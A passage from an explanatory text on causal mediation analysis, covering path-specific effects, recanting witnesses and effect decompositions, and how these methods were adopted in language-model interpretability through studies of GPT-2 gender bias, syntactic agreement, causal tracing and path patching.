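S(a, P(a), B(P(a)), K(H(a'))).

Headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so the expression contains only one value of H, and two separate experiments are enough. The first measures the share of patients who take painkillers without AZT, say 20%. The second gives everyone AZT, assigns painkillers at random and measures survival, say 70% with painkillers and 80% without. If painkiller use stayed at its rate without AZT, survival on AZT would be 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 80% = 78%. If 60% of patients actually take painkillers when they are on AZT, survival is 74%, so the path through headaches and painkillers lowers survival by 4 percentage points.

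Combining the two experiments is valid only if how much painkiller a patient would use without AZT is unrelated to how well she would survive on AZT at a given level of painkillers. This is the cross-world independence described in the previous section. It holds if no hidden factor influences two of the variables in the graph, and Avin and colleagues assume this for their positive result.

The same assumption isn't enough for the antibiotics version, because whatever makes a patient prone to pneumonia affects both her need for antibiotics without AZT and her survival with it. If we combined the two experiments anyway in the simplified example, we would conclude that 4/9 of patients die, which is wrong in both versions. Assuming that P(a) and P(a') are independent wouldn't help either, since a patient who tends to get pneumonia without AZT probably also tends to get it with AZT.

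### Two rules and the recanting witness

Writing out nested expressions is tedious in larger graphs, so Avin and colleagues give two rules for moving the blocked arrows without changing the effect.

Under the first rule, if every arrow out of a variable is blocked, we can unblock them all and block the arrows into the variable instead. The variable then takes its baseline value, which was already the only value it passed on.

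The second rule removes redundant blocks. A blocked arrow can be unblocked if every path from the cause to the outcome through it is also blocked further upstream, because the variable at the arrow's tail is then already at baseline.

In the painkiller version, the only arrow out of painkillers is blocked. The first rule moves the block back to the arrow from headaches to painkillers, and then to the arrow from AZT to headaches, so the effect is the same as if AZT caused no extra headaches. In the antibiotics version, the first rule moves the block back to the arrow from pneumonia to antibiotics. The rule can't move it further because pneumonia also has an unblocked arrow to survival.

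These are the only two ways the process can end. If all the remaining blocked arrows leave the cause itself, experiments can reveal the effect, provided that no hidden factor influences two variables. If a block gets stuck at a later variable, they can't. We can check this on the original graph without applying the rules, by looking for a variable R, other than the cause, such that

- a path of kept arrows runs from the cause to R,
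- a path of kept arrows runs from R to the outcome, and
- another path from R to the outcome contains a blocked arrow.

Avin and colleagues call R a recanting witness because, like a witness who changes her story, R takes its treated value for one path and its baseline value for another. They call the pattern a kite because one line runs from the cause to R, then splits into two that meet again at the outcome.

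Recanting witnesses can also occur in the ordinary indirect effect through a single mediator. Steen and Vansteelandt discuss a trial that invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and sent 552 others a booklet. The workshops may improve mental health (Y) by helping people find work (M). They may also increase confidence (L), which helps people find work and improves mental health in other ways. The pure indirect effect through work uses the employment a person would have after the workshop, M(a), which depends on her confidence after the workshop. The rest of the expression uses her confidence without the workshop, so confidence is a recanting witness. Zhou and Wodtke (2025) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* that measuring confidence doesn't solve the problem for this graph.

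A narrower effect causes no such difficulty. If we keep only the path from the workshop to work to mental health, and leave out the path that goes through confidence first, the outcome is Y(a', L(a'), M(a, L(a'))). Confidence has its baseline value throughout, so it is not a recanting witness. In a randomised trial with no hidden common causes, the average is

Σₗ Σₘ E(Y | a', l, m) P(m | a, l) P(l | a'),

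which is the mediation formula with one more variable.

Linear models are an exception to the criterion because in them the cause shifts a variable by the same amount in everyone. If AZT raised each patient's temperature by exactly one degree, we could subtract one degree from a patient's temperature on AZT to find what it would have been without the drug, and no combinations would be unknown. Wright's path analysis relied on this property and could assign an effect to every path, including paths that share a variable.

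### Interventions on nodes, edges and paths

*Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions* (Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) places these results in a hierarchy of three kinds of intervention. A node intervention sets a variable (a node in the graph), and everything downstream responds to the new value. An edge intervention sets a variable only along one edge, an arrow from it to a variable it directly affects. For example, setting A to a on its edge to Y and to a' on its edge to M gives Y(a, M(a')). A path intervention sets a variable only along one path, even if another path begins with the same edge.

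| Intervention | Example | What an analyst needs in order to estimate the result |
|---|---|---|
| Node | Y(a) | assumptions about one world at a time, which experiments can test in principle |
| Edge | Y(a, M(a')) | cross-world independence as well |
| Path | S(a, P(a), B(P(a')), K(H(a))) | more than cross-world independence, such as a linear model |

Each row includes the one above it as a special case. An edge intervention that gives every edge out of a variable the same value is a node intervention, and a path intervention that gives the same value to all paths beginning with the same edge is an edge intervention. The antibiotics question can't be expressed as an edge intervention, because the paths AZT → pneumonia → survival and AZT → pneumonia → antibiotics → survival begin with the same edge but need different values. A recanting witness is one form of this conflict.

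Edge interventions on people make sense only if someone could in principle change the part of the treatment that acts along one edge, as with the nicotine in cigarettes. The calculation does not require such a component, and an edge intervention can reveal things about a system that node interventions on its inputs cannot. *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (2026) illustrates this with the distributive law. A system that computes x(y + z) and one that computes xy + xz give the same output for every choice of x, y and z. With y = 2 and z = 3, both give 5 when x is 1 and 0 when x is 0. But the second system uses x in two multiplications, and changing x from 1 to 0 in only the first gives 3. The same change in x(y + z), which uses x once, gives 0.

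Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen also show that the definition of an effect can depend on where its paths begin. In their HIV example, researchers want to know whether a drug regimen gave disappointing results because the drugs worked badly or because patients failed to take them. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen define the effect through adherence as the effect along paths whose first edge runs from the drug to adherence. This excludes doses that a patient skips because the drug makes her ill, since that path begins with the edge from the drug to toxicity. Including that path would make toxicity a recanting witness, because toxicity also affects health in other ways.

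Blocking edges inside the graph, as Avin and colleagues do, can select more sets of paths than setting the edges that leave the cause, but it can't select every set. Suppose that two routes lead from the cause into a variable R and two lead from R to the outcome, forming four paths. A researcher may want to keep only the path that takes the first route in and the first route out, and the path that takes the second route in and the second route out. Keeping both requires keeping every edge, which also keeps the two paths that combine a first route with a second. A path intervention can separate them by computing R twice. For the first route out, R is computed with the treated value from the first route in and the baseline value from the second. For the second route out, R is computed with the baseline value from the first route in and the treated value from the second.

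### Many ways to split one effect

After defining an effect for each path, a researcher may want to divide the total effect among the paths. In *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2015) consider how heavy drinking raises blood pressure. It may act through body mass index, through the liver enzyme GGT, through both in sequence, or through neither. Any cause with two mediators, M₁ and M₂, has these four kinds of path to its outcome if M₁ can affect M₂.

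The effect along any one of the four paths depends on whether each of the other three carries its baseline or treatment value, so each path's effect has 2³ = 8 versions. There are 8⁴ = 4,096 ways to choose one version for each path, but only 24 of them add up to the total effect for every model. These correspond to the 24 orders in which we can switch the four paths from baseline to treatment one at a time. With n mediators in sequence, there are (2ⁿ)! such decompositions, or 40,320 for three mediators.

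A small example shows how much the order can matter. Let the cause A go from 0 to 1, and let

M₁ = A, M₂ = A + M₁, Y = A + M₁M₂.

The total effect is 1 + 1 × 2 = 3. If we write d, p₁, p₂ and p₁₂ for the values of A carried by the direct path, the path through M₁ alone, the path through M₂ alone and the path through both, the outcome is

Y = d + p₁(p₂ + p₁₂).

| How we switch the paths | Direct | M₁ alone | M₂ alone | M₁ then M₂ | Sum |
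|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each on its own, from baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| In the order d, p₁, p₂, p₁₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| In the order d, p₂, p₁, p₁₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| In the order d, p₂, p₁₂, p₁ | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The effect through M₁ alone can be 0, 1 or 2. The first row contains the pure effects that Avin and colleagues define, which add up to only one third of the total. The rest comes from interactions, which appear only when at least two paths carry the treatment. Daniel and colleagues note that Albert and Nelson had divided each pure effect by the sum of all the pure effects. In the example, this would assign 100% of the effect to the direct path, although it contributes only 1 of the 3 points in every order. Such shares are not comparable to the "proportion mediated" that researchers report for a single mediator.

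With people, there's a further obstacle to a four-way split. Separating the path through M₁ alone from the path through both M₁ and M₂ requires M₁ to take one value for Y and another for M₂, so M₁ is a recanting witness. Daniel and colleagues show that in a linear model with interaction terms, some of the path-specific effects depend on the covariance between a person's M₁ with the exposure and her M₁ without it. Nobody can observe this covariance.

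Zhou and Wodtke avoid the problem by keeping those two paths together, which gives three components: the direct effect, the effect through M₂ alone, and everything that passes through M₁. If we switch them in that order in the example, they are 1, 0 and 2. This split is less informative, but we can estimate it from ordinary data if there are no hidden common causes and cross-world independence holds.

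### What remains of the problem in a network

Recanting witnesses are common in transformers because each component adds its output to the residual stream, from which many later components read. An earlier head therefore usually feeds both the paths a researcher wants to test and those she wants to hold fixed. In the IOI circuit, for example, the S-inhibition heads affect name mover 9.9 and the other name movers. If a researcher noises only head 9.9, the S-inhibition heads' corrupted output influences the logits through 9.9, while their clean output influences them through the other name movers. The S-inhibition heads are thus recanting witnesses, as confidence is in the job-search trial.

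But the criterion of Avin and colleagues concerns what experiments can reveal when the background factors that make people differ are hidden. Experiments could not answer the AZT question because nobody could see the same patient's pneumonia both with and without the drug. A transformer has no hidden factors, so we can run it on both prompts, record both values of every activation and send each value along the path we choose, for instance by copying the input once per path. We can then compute the nested quantity and average it over many prompts without an independence assumption. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen suggest a similar exception for digital circuits, where one might be able to construct the conflicting responses of logic gates.

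Paths can interact even when we can compute the effect along each one. In the example with M₁ and M₂, we knew every function and every value, but the effect through M₁ was still 0, 1 or 2, depending on the values on the other paths. A researcher who patches one path in a transformer also has to choose which prompt supplies the values on all the other paths, and her result is incomplete unless she reports that choice.

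## How did mediation analysis reach language models?

Researchers first calculated natural direct and indirect effects inside a language model in 2020. Before then, most researchers studied these models in one of two ways. Some checked a model's predictions on carefully chosen sentences, which doesn't show which parts of the model produced those predictions. Others trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property of the text, such as its grammatical structure, from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

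A third approach, changing activations and observing the output, was only beginning. In their survey of the field, *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) date the first hints of it to 2017 and 2018. In 2019 Zhao and Hastie used mediation analysis to interpret machine-learning models, but they measured only total and controlled direct effects, neither of which shows how much of an effect passes through a particular component.

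### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) added the missing indirect effect in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (natural language processing). They adapted Pearl's example of the drug, the headache and the aspirin, replacing the aspirin with a neuron. A neuron here is one number in a layer's vector for a token. The prompt influences the neuron, which in turn influences the next word.

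Their best-known prompt is "The nurse said that". The outcome is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype, divided by the probability of the one that fits it:

Y = P(he) / P(she)

A value of 1 means no bias. In their worked example, the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so the ratio of "he" to "she" is 0.14. An intervention called set-gender replaces "nurse" with "man", and the ratio rises to 13.1. For professions with a male stereotype, such as "doctor", the new word is "woman" and the ratio is "she" to "he".

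If a' is the original prompt and a the edited one, their three effects are averages over prompts of the following quantities:

- Total effect: Y(a) / Y(a') − 1
- Natural direct effect: Y(a, M(a')) / Y(a') − 1
- Natural indirect effect: Y(a', M(a)) / Y(a') − 1

The total effect for the nurse is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To find a neuron's indirect effect, we run "The man said that", store the neuron's value at "man", and use it to replace the neuron's value at "nurse" when we run the original prompt. The original prompt is the baseline, so this is a pure indirect effect, as in Pearl's definition, divided by Y(a'). Vig and colleagues divided by Y(a') because the ratio varied so much from prompt to prompt. The direct effect is also pure.

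The neuron experiments combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts. For the attention head experiments, Vig and colleagues used Winobias and Winogender, two existing sets of sentences that test how a system interprets pronouns. One prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" suggests the farmer. The intervention changes "she" to "he".

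The mediator in these experiments was a head's attention weights, while the values the head reads still came from the original prompt. The IOI experiments patched a head's whole output, which also includes any effect that passes through those values, so "the effect of a head" is broader there.

### A few heads and a few neurons

Vig and colleagues tested five sizes of GPT-2, from a reduced 6-layer version to the 48-layer XL. Total effects on the profession prompts ranged from 97 to 225. The total effect was 0.12 in a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights, so the bias came from training.

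The effects were concentrated in a small part of the network. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect on Winobias as patching all of them. The researchers chose these heads one at a time, always adding the one that raised the effect most, and the first six were all in layers 4 and 5. Patching 4% of the neurons was enough to match the effect of patching all of them, and more than half of these were in the embedding and the first layer. Many of the other heads and neurons reduced the effect, so patching everything gives a net figure, which a small set chosen for its large positive effects can match.

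Heads and neurons differed in how their effects combined. Vig and colleagues found that the indirect effects of individual heads summed to within about 11% of the effect of patching all heads together. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the individual effects summed to 4.0, but the joint effect was 112.3. They concluded that neurons act synergistically.

Part of that synergy may come from the outcome measure. The ratio P(he)/P(she) is the exponential of the difference between two logits, so when a component adds to the logit difference, it multiplies the ratio. Suppose two components contribute equally to the roughly 94-fold increase in the nurse example and don't interact on the logit scale. Each multiplies the ratio by 9.7 when patched alone, which counts as an effect of 8.7. The two effects sum to about 17, while the joint effect is 93. This discrepancy matters less on Winobias, where GPT-2 small's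 total effect was only 0.25, because the two scales nearly agree for small changes.

### Direct and indirect effects that nearly added up

For attention heads, the direct and indirect effects nearly summed to the total effect, which Vig and colleagues called surprising in such a nonlinear model. This held for the ten heads with the largest indirect effects in GPT-2 small, and also when they patched all heads at once. The second result is stronger evidence, because any interaction involving a single head with a small effect is likely to be small beside the total, so the sum would be close anyway. In every model except the smallest, the indirect effect through all the heads together was larger than the direct effect that bypassed them.

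Vig and colleagues showed that the sum is exact if, for every prompt,

Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')) = Y(a', M(a)) − Y(a').

The left side is the total indirect effect and the right side the pure one, so the condition means that the mediated interaction is zero. Epidemiologists have to assume this, as Robins and Greenland did, but Vig and colleagues could check it because they could run all four combinations. When they plotted total against pure effects across every head and every Winobias example, the best-fitting line had a slope of 1.04 and an intercept of zero, so the total effect was on average only slightly larger than the pure one. The line explained 78% of the variation, so particular heads and sentences could still have sizeable interactions. Vaidvanathan and colleagues later attributed the near-additivity to the edit being small, a single pronoun.

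### Subject-verb agreement

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) applied the same method to grammar. Their intervention changes the number of the subject, for example from "The athlete" to "The athletes". Their outcome is the probability of the verb form that was wrong before the change ("confuse") divided by the probability of the form that was right ("confuses"). They used Vig and colleagues' formula for the natural indirect effect, with the unedited prompt as baseline, so it is again the pure indirect effect. They sampled 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures.

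When the verb directly followed the subject, total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000, far larger than those for gender bias. We would expect this, because a language model's training directly rewards correct grammar.

The indirect effects of neurons followed two patterns in GPT-2. When the verb came right after its subject, the effects grew towards the last layer. When anything stood between them, even one adverb, the effects peaked at the embedding and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Finlayson and colleagues interpreted this as two distinct mechanisms for agreement. They found the same two patterns in Transformer-XL, another left-to-right model, but only one in XLNet, which processes words in many different orders during training.

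Part of the contrast may have a simpler explanation. We would see the fall to zero if the patched neurons were at the subject's position, just as Vig and colleagues' neurons were at the profession word. A last-layer neuron at that position can influence only the prediction of the next word, so it cannot affect the verb if an adverb comes first. Neurons in earlier layers can still affect a later verb because attention heads above them carry information forward.

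Finlayson and colleagues also studied attention heads but found no consistent results. Five years later, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) says that researchers have still largely not used causal methods to study how grammatical constructions share heads.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where GPT-2 XL stores facts. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose correct continuation is "Seattle":

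1. In the clean run, they store all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer.
3. In the restored run, they corrupt the subject again but reset one activation to its clean value.

The indirect effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. The corrupted run is the baseline, so this is also a pure indirect effect, and the method is a form of denoising.

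Over 1,000 factual statements, the average total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream only at layer 15 on the last token of the subject recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. The stream at layer 16 mostly contains what was already there at layer 15, so effects at neighbouring layers overlap, and we can't add them up to find how much of the total effect passes through the middle layers.

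A clean state restored at one layer can affect the output through the MLPs above it or by routes that bypass them. To separate these routes, Meng and colleagues restored the clean state but held the MLP outputs at that token at their values from the corrupted run, letting everything else recompute. With the MLPs severed, restoring the lowest layers had almost no effect, while restoring higher layers worked nearly as well as before. Severing the attention modules produced no such change. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle-layer MLPs recall the fact, and then edited facts by changing the weights of one of these MLPs.

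They describe the severed test as "a way of probing path-specific effects" and cite Pearl's 2001 paper for the term. The description is accurate because the frozen MLPs carry baseline values, as blocked paths must. This makes the restored state a recanting witness. But the test blocks only the MLPs at one token, so the remaining paths can still pass through MLPs at other positions.

The effect that remains after severing the MLPs is the pure effect along the open paths. Because pure and total effects along complementary paths add up to the overall effect, the effect that disappears is the total effect along the paths through the severed MLPs, including their interactions with the open paths. The result therefore shows that a clean state in the lowest layers depends on the MLPs for its effect, but not that the MLPs could produce the effect if the other paths stayed corrupted.

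In 2020, Vig and colleagues had proposed studying path-specific effects as a promising next step. The severed test was a simple version of this kind of analysis, and researchers used it again in MEMIT, a method for editing thousands of facts at once. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) calls it severed causal tracing. Wang and colleagues' path patching also dates from 2022.

### What the field borrowed and what it dropped

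The citations form a clear line. Vig and colleagues took their definitions from Pearl and also cited Robins and Greenland. Finlayson and colleagues cited all three, and Meng and colleagues cited Pearl and Vig. With the definitions came the vocabulary of interventions, mediators and natural effects. The three studies nevertheless chose different baselines:

| Study | Baseline run | Run that supplies the patched value | Outcome |
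|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | original prompt | prompt with the gender changed | ratio of probabilities |
| Finlayson and colleagues | original prompt | prompt with the number changed | ratio of probabilities |
| Meng and colleagues | corrupted prompt | original prompt | probability |

All three measure pure indirect effects relative to their own baselines. The first two measure how far one altered component can move the model away from its usual answer, while the third measures how far one intact component can move it back. If we called the original prompt the treatment in every row, the patches in the first two would be noising and would measure total indirect effects with the sign reversed.

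None of these studies uses the mediation formula or assumes cross-world independence, as researchers do when they estimate effects from data on people. Neither is necessary here because, as Vig and colleagues note, a researcher can observe the same sentence under any intervention.

Meng and colleagues also left out the direct effect, which they had found "noisy and uninformative". Measuring the direct effect requires the run Y(a, M(a')), and without that run nobody can calculate the mediated interaction or repeat Vig and colleagues' check.

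In epidemiology, an average effect belongs to a defined group of people. An average over sentences also needs a defined group, and a model's transparency does not determine which sentences to include. Vig and colleagues called their example sentences a population of units, but took them from templates and test sets. For Winobias, they mostly reported results on a selection, made by removing every sentence with a negative total effect and then the lowest quarter of the rest. For GPT-2 small, this left 87 of 160 sentences and more than doubled the total effect, from 0.115 to 0.249. These results describe only the sentences that were kept, just as a drug trial that removed patients who responded badly could describe only the remaining patients. The selection also differed between models, which complicates comparisons between model sizes.

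By 2026, some definitions of the indirect effect no longer averaged over inputs. Mueller and colleagues define it for a single input. This is valid for a deterministic model, but the effect on one prompt may be a poor guide to the effect on another. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports that exact single-input scores vary widely, and argues that a component's effect is better treated as a random variable than as a fixed property.

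Mueller and colleagues describe Vig and colleagues' method as an application of Pearl's causal framework and say it opened a line of research that became foundational. They propose classifying the whole field by the kind of mediator each study uses. They also say that the field overlaps only partly with causal inference, since some popular tools in mechanistic interpretability find correlations and involve no intervention.

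The survey's definition is looser than Pearl's about the baseline. Its equation takes the outcome on a prompt x and subtracts the outcome on x after a patch. If the patched value comes from a second prompt, x', and x is the treatment, this is Y(a) − Y(a, M(a')), the total indirect effect. The survey's diagram subtracts in the opposite order and defines the total effect as the change from x to x', so x is the baseline and the indirect effect is pure. Both versions compare the same two runs and differ only in which prompt is the baseline.

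## What does path patching compute, step by step?

Path patching changes only what a component sends along chosen paths, whereas activation patching changes everything it sends to the rest of the model. Researchers use the name "path patching" for two procedures. Wang and colleagues introduced the first, which measures how one attention head affects another or the logits. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) generalised it to any set of paths from the input to the output.

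### From one head to another

The procedure of Wang and colleagues needs a clean prompt, a corrupted prompt, a sender and a receiver. The sender is an attention head. The receiver is the query, key or value of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes the logits. Suppose a researcher wants to know how S-inhibition head 7.3 affects name mover 9.9 through its query. She runs the model four times:

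1. She runs it on the corrupted prompt and stores all the activations.
2. She runs it on the clean prompt and stores all the activations.
3. She runs it on the clean prompt again, but gives head 7.3 its output from the first run and holds every other head at its output from the second. The MLPs and layer normalisations recompute. She stores the query that head 9.9 would form from this altered residual stream.
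4. She runs it on the clean prompt once more, replaces 9.9's query with the stored one, and lets everything after it recompute.

The effect is the logit difference in the second run minus the logit difference in the fourth. Wang and colleagues averaged it over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

The third run is necessary because head 7.3 also influences the heads in layer 8, which in turn influence 9.9. Holding those heads at their clean values removes every route from sender to receiver that goes through a third head. The fourth run then lets the altered query have its full effect on the logits, including any effect through later heads. If H is the output of 7.3, O the outputs of the other heads and Q the query of 9.9, the outcome of the fourth run is

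Y(a, Q(a, H(a'), O(a))).

This is the kind of nested quantity that defines path-specific effects. When the receiver is the final residual stream, the fourth run only has to apply the last layer normalisation and the unembedding.

### A "direct" effect covers many paths

Wang and colleagues call the effect of the sender on the receiver direct, but they freeze only the heads. They recompute the MLPs between the two, so the sender's corrupted output also affects the receiver through those MLPs. Heads 7.3 and 9.9 have two MLPs between them, in layers 7 and 8. The sender's output can go through either, both or neither, which makes four routes. There are three MLPs and eight routes between head 9.9 and the logits, and seven MLPs and 128 routes between duplicate-token head 0.1 and the values of head 7.3. All the routes stay at one token position, because only attention heads move information between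 positions.

If the corrupted output of head 7.3 makes the residual stream larger, layer normalisation scales down what head 9.9 receives from every other head, even though those heads are frozen. This change also counts towards the direct effect of 7.3.

The word "direct" is still correct for a causal graph in which the heads are the only variables and the MLPs are part of the functions that connect them. The direct effect of the birth-control pill is also relative to the graph, since the pill acts on the blood through many chemical steps that the graph omits. Wang and colleagues recompute the MLPs, so a head's direct effect includes whatever the MLPs do to its output on the way, and is not the effect of a single connection in the network. The MLPs may contribute much of this effect. They found that GPT-2 small still performed the IOI task well when they knocked out any one MLP other than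 the first, but failed when they knocked out all the MLPs after the first. Merullo and colleagues also recompute the MLPs, so their direct effects have the same meaning.

The patch also includes every path from the prompt into head 7.3, because it uses that head's whole corrupted output, and every path from head 9.9 to the logits. Of the roughly 10¹⁷ paths in GPT-2 small, about 4 × 10¹³ go through 7.3 and then directly to 9.9, ignoring token positions and the split into queries, keys and values.

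### Working backwards from the logits

To find the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues started with the final residual stream as the receiver and tried every head as the sender. Corrupting heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference most, and corrupting 10.7 and 11.10 raised it. They then used the first three, the name movers, as receivers and found that four S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) had a large effect through the name movers' queries. By patching the values of the S-inhibition heads, they found the duplicate-token and induction heads, and by patching the keys of the induction heads, they found the previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11.

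The sign of an effect can depend on whether the receiver is a head's query, key or value. Duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 influence the S-inhibition heads through the S-inhibition heads' keys and values, but in opposite directions. Patching every input that the S-inhibition heads receive from 0.1 and 3.0 would show only the net effect.

With several receivers, the procedure omits any effect that travels from one receiver's output into another receiver's query. Suppose the receivers are the queries of heads 9.9 and 10.0. In the fourth run, the altered query changes the output of 9.9, which would normally affect the query of 10.0. But the researcher has already set that query to its value from the third run, in which 9.9 was frozen. Wang and colleagues used ordinary activation patching when they wanted to include such interactions in their study of the S-inhibition heads as a group.

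Merullo and colleagues used the same backward search in GPT-2 medium to compare IOI with a task in which the model must name the colour of one of three coloured objects described in the prompt. Many of the same mover heads write the answer in both tasks, but different heads control where they attend. The movers' queries depend on S-inhibition heads in IOI, whereas in the colour task they depend on "content gatherer" heads, which bring information about the object in question to the end of the prompt. Patching the inhibition heads' effect on the movers even improved the colour task's logit difference by 1–3%. When only the most important 2% of heads were kept for each task, the two circuits shared 25 of 32 heads, or 78%. The connections between heads are the same in both tasks because the weights are the same, but the measured path effects differ because they also depend on the prompts.

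### One copy of the input for each path

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wanted to select any set of paths, not only those through one sender and receiver. They explain their method with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, where each layer adds its output to what it receives:

A = f₀(x) + x

Y = f₁(A) + A

They don't specify the two functions. If we choose f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(z) = z², an input of 1 gives A = 3 and Y = 9 + 3 = 12, and an input of 0 gives Y = 0. Here 1 is the reference input, which corresponds to the clean prompt, and 0 is the counterfactual input, which corresponds to the corrupted prompt.

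The sum A feeds both f₁ and the output, so we cannot change what f₁ receives by changing x without also changing what the output receives. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues solve this by expanding the graph into a tree. Wherever two later steps use the same result, they copy that result and everything that leads to it, until each step has a copy of its own. The tree ends in one copy of the input for each path:

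Y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

With our functions, this is (2x₃ + x₂)² + 2x₁ + x₀. If all four copies have the same value, the tree gives the same output as the original network. To patch a path, we give its copy the counterfactual input and leave the reference input in the others.

| Path | Copy | Fall in output when only this copy changes from 1 to 0 | Rise in output when only this copy changes from 0 to 1 |
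|---|---|---|---|
| x → f₀ → A → f₁ → Y | x₃ | 8 | 4 |
| x → A → f₁ → Y | x₂ | 5 | 1 |
| x → f₀ → A → Y | x₁ | 2 | 2 |
| x → A → Y | x₀ | 1 | 1 |

Patching the first path lowers the output from 12 to 4, and patching the second lowers it from 12 to 7. These falls of 8 and 5 add up to 13, but patching both paths lowers the output to 3, a fall of only 9. The difference comes from the middle term of (2x₃ + x₂)² = 4x₃² + 4x₃x₂ + x₂², which is 4 when both copies are 1 and 0 if either becomes 0. Each separate patch removes this whole term, so adding the two falls counts it twice. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove more generally that the effect of patching several components together is the sum of their separate effects plus a correction for every pair and every larger group. In this example, the correction for the pair of paths is −4.

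The same term explains why the first path has two different effects. Starting from the reference run and removing the path lowers the output by 8. Starting from the counterfactual run and adding the path raises the output by only 4, because the middle term also depends on x₂. The total effect along the path is 8, and the pure effect is 4. For each of the two linear paths that go around f₁, the total and pure effects are equal.

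If there is only one receiver, Wang and colleagues' procedure is a special case of this one. It gives the corrupted prompt to every copy whose path runs through the sender and then reaches the receiver without passing through another head, and the clean prompt to all other copies.

Path patching does not require building the full tree, which would have around 10¹⁷ copies of the prompt for GPT-2 small. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give every patched path the same counterfactual input, so their software can compute each repeated term once and store it. They also argue that sharing one counterfactual is more realistic than using a different one for each path. Suppose three components compute the same function and a later component averages their outputs. With a shared counterfactual, the average is a value the model would produce on that input, whereas three different counterfactuals may produce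 an average unlike those the rest of the model normally receives. Sharing the counterfactual also lets two paths that normally cancel keep cancelling, for instance when f₀ learns to erase part of what x carries.

### Is the result Pearl's path-specific effect?

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues state that their patched output exactly equals Pearl's path-specific effect. For the two to match, Pearl's baseline has to be the reference input, and his selected paths have to be the ones that receive the counterfactual. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call these paths "unimportant" because they patch the paths they expect not to matter and leave the important ones unpatched.

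The claim holds for the first path in the table. In the effect subgraph of Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, we keep the arrows along x → f₀ → A → f₁ → Y and block the other two, x → A and A → Y. When x changes from 1 to 0, f₀ falls from 2 to 0. A still receives the baseline value of x along the blocked arrow, so A becomes 1 + 0 = 1, and f₁ becomes 1² = 1. Y adds f₁ to the baseline value of A, which gives 1 + 3 = 4, the same result as path patching.

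The patched output of 4 is an outcome, but Avin and colleagues define the effect as a difference between outcomes. A researcher gets the effect by subtracting the reference output from the patched output, which gives 4 − 12 = −8.

A more serious limit is that no effect subgraph can select only the first and last paths in the table, x → f₀ → A → f₁ → Y and x → A → Y. To patch just these two, we set x₃ and x₀ to 0 and leave x₂ and x₁ at 1, so the output is (0 + 1)² + 2 + 0 = 3. But the two paths together use all six arrows in the graph, so a subgraph that keeps both must keep every arrow. It therefore also selects the other two paths, and the output is 0.

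The tree can separate them because it computes A twice. The copy of A that feeds f₁ is 1, and the copy that goes straight to the output is 2. A takes neither value in the original network, where it is 3 on the reference input and 0 on the counterfactual.

In this small network there are 16 ways to choose which of the four paths to patch. Effect subgraphs can describe 10 of them, and another four if we swap the roles of the two inputs, so that 0 is the baseline and the selected paths carry the reference value. They cannot describe the remaining two choices, which are to patch the pair of paths above or to patch the other pair. Such cases are far more common in a deep network, where paths meet and separate at every layer.

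The exact counterpart of path patching in the causal literature is therefore the path intervention of Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen, which sets a variable to a value only along one path. Their definition requires that no path in the set be the beginning of another, because the two could then be assigned different values along the same route. The paths in a tree expansion always meet this requirement because they all run from the input to the output. The result equals Pearl's original quantity only for sets of paths that an effect subgraph can select.

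### Copied inputs and separable treatments

A network with several copies of its input resembles a treatment with separable components, such as a cigarette that delivers nicotine and other substances. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it helps show which part of their experiment would be impossible with people. Robins and colleagues describe a version of the causal graph in which the treatment has one component for each variable it directly affects. Like these components, the copies of the input have the same value in every ordinary run and differ only when a researcher intervenes.

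The tree divides the input more finely than the graph of Robins and colleagues, because it has a copy of the input for each path, not just for each arrow that leaves the input. In the two-layer network, x directly affects f₀ and A, so their graph would split x into two components. If we set the component that feeds f₀ to 0 and the other to 1, A is 1 wherever the network uses it and the output is 2. This changes x₃ and x₁ together. Changing x₃ alone requires A to have two values at once. A program can do this by computing A twice, but no new kind of cigarette could give a smoker two blood pressures at once.

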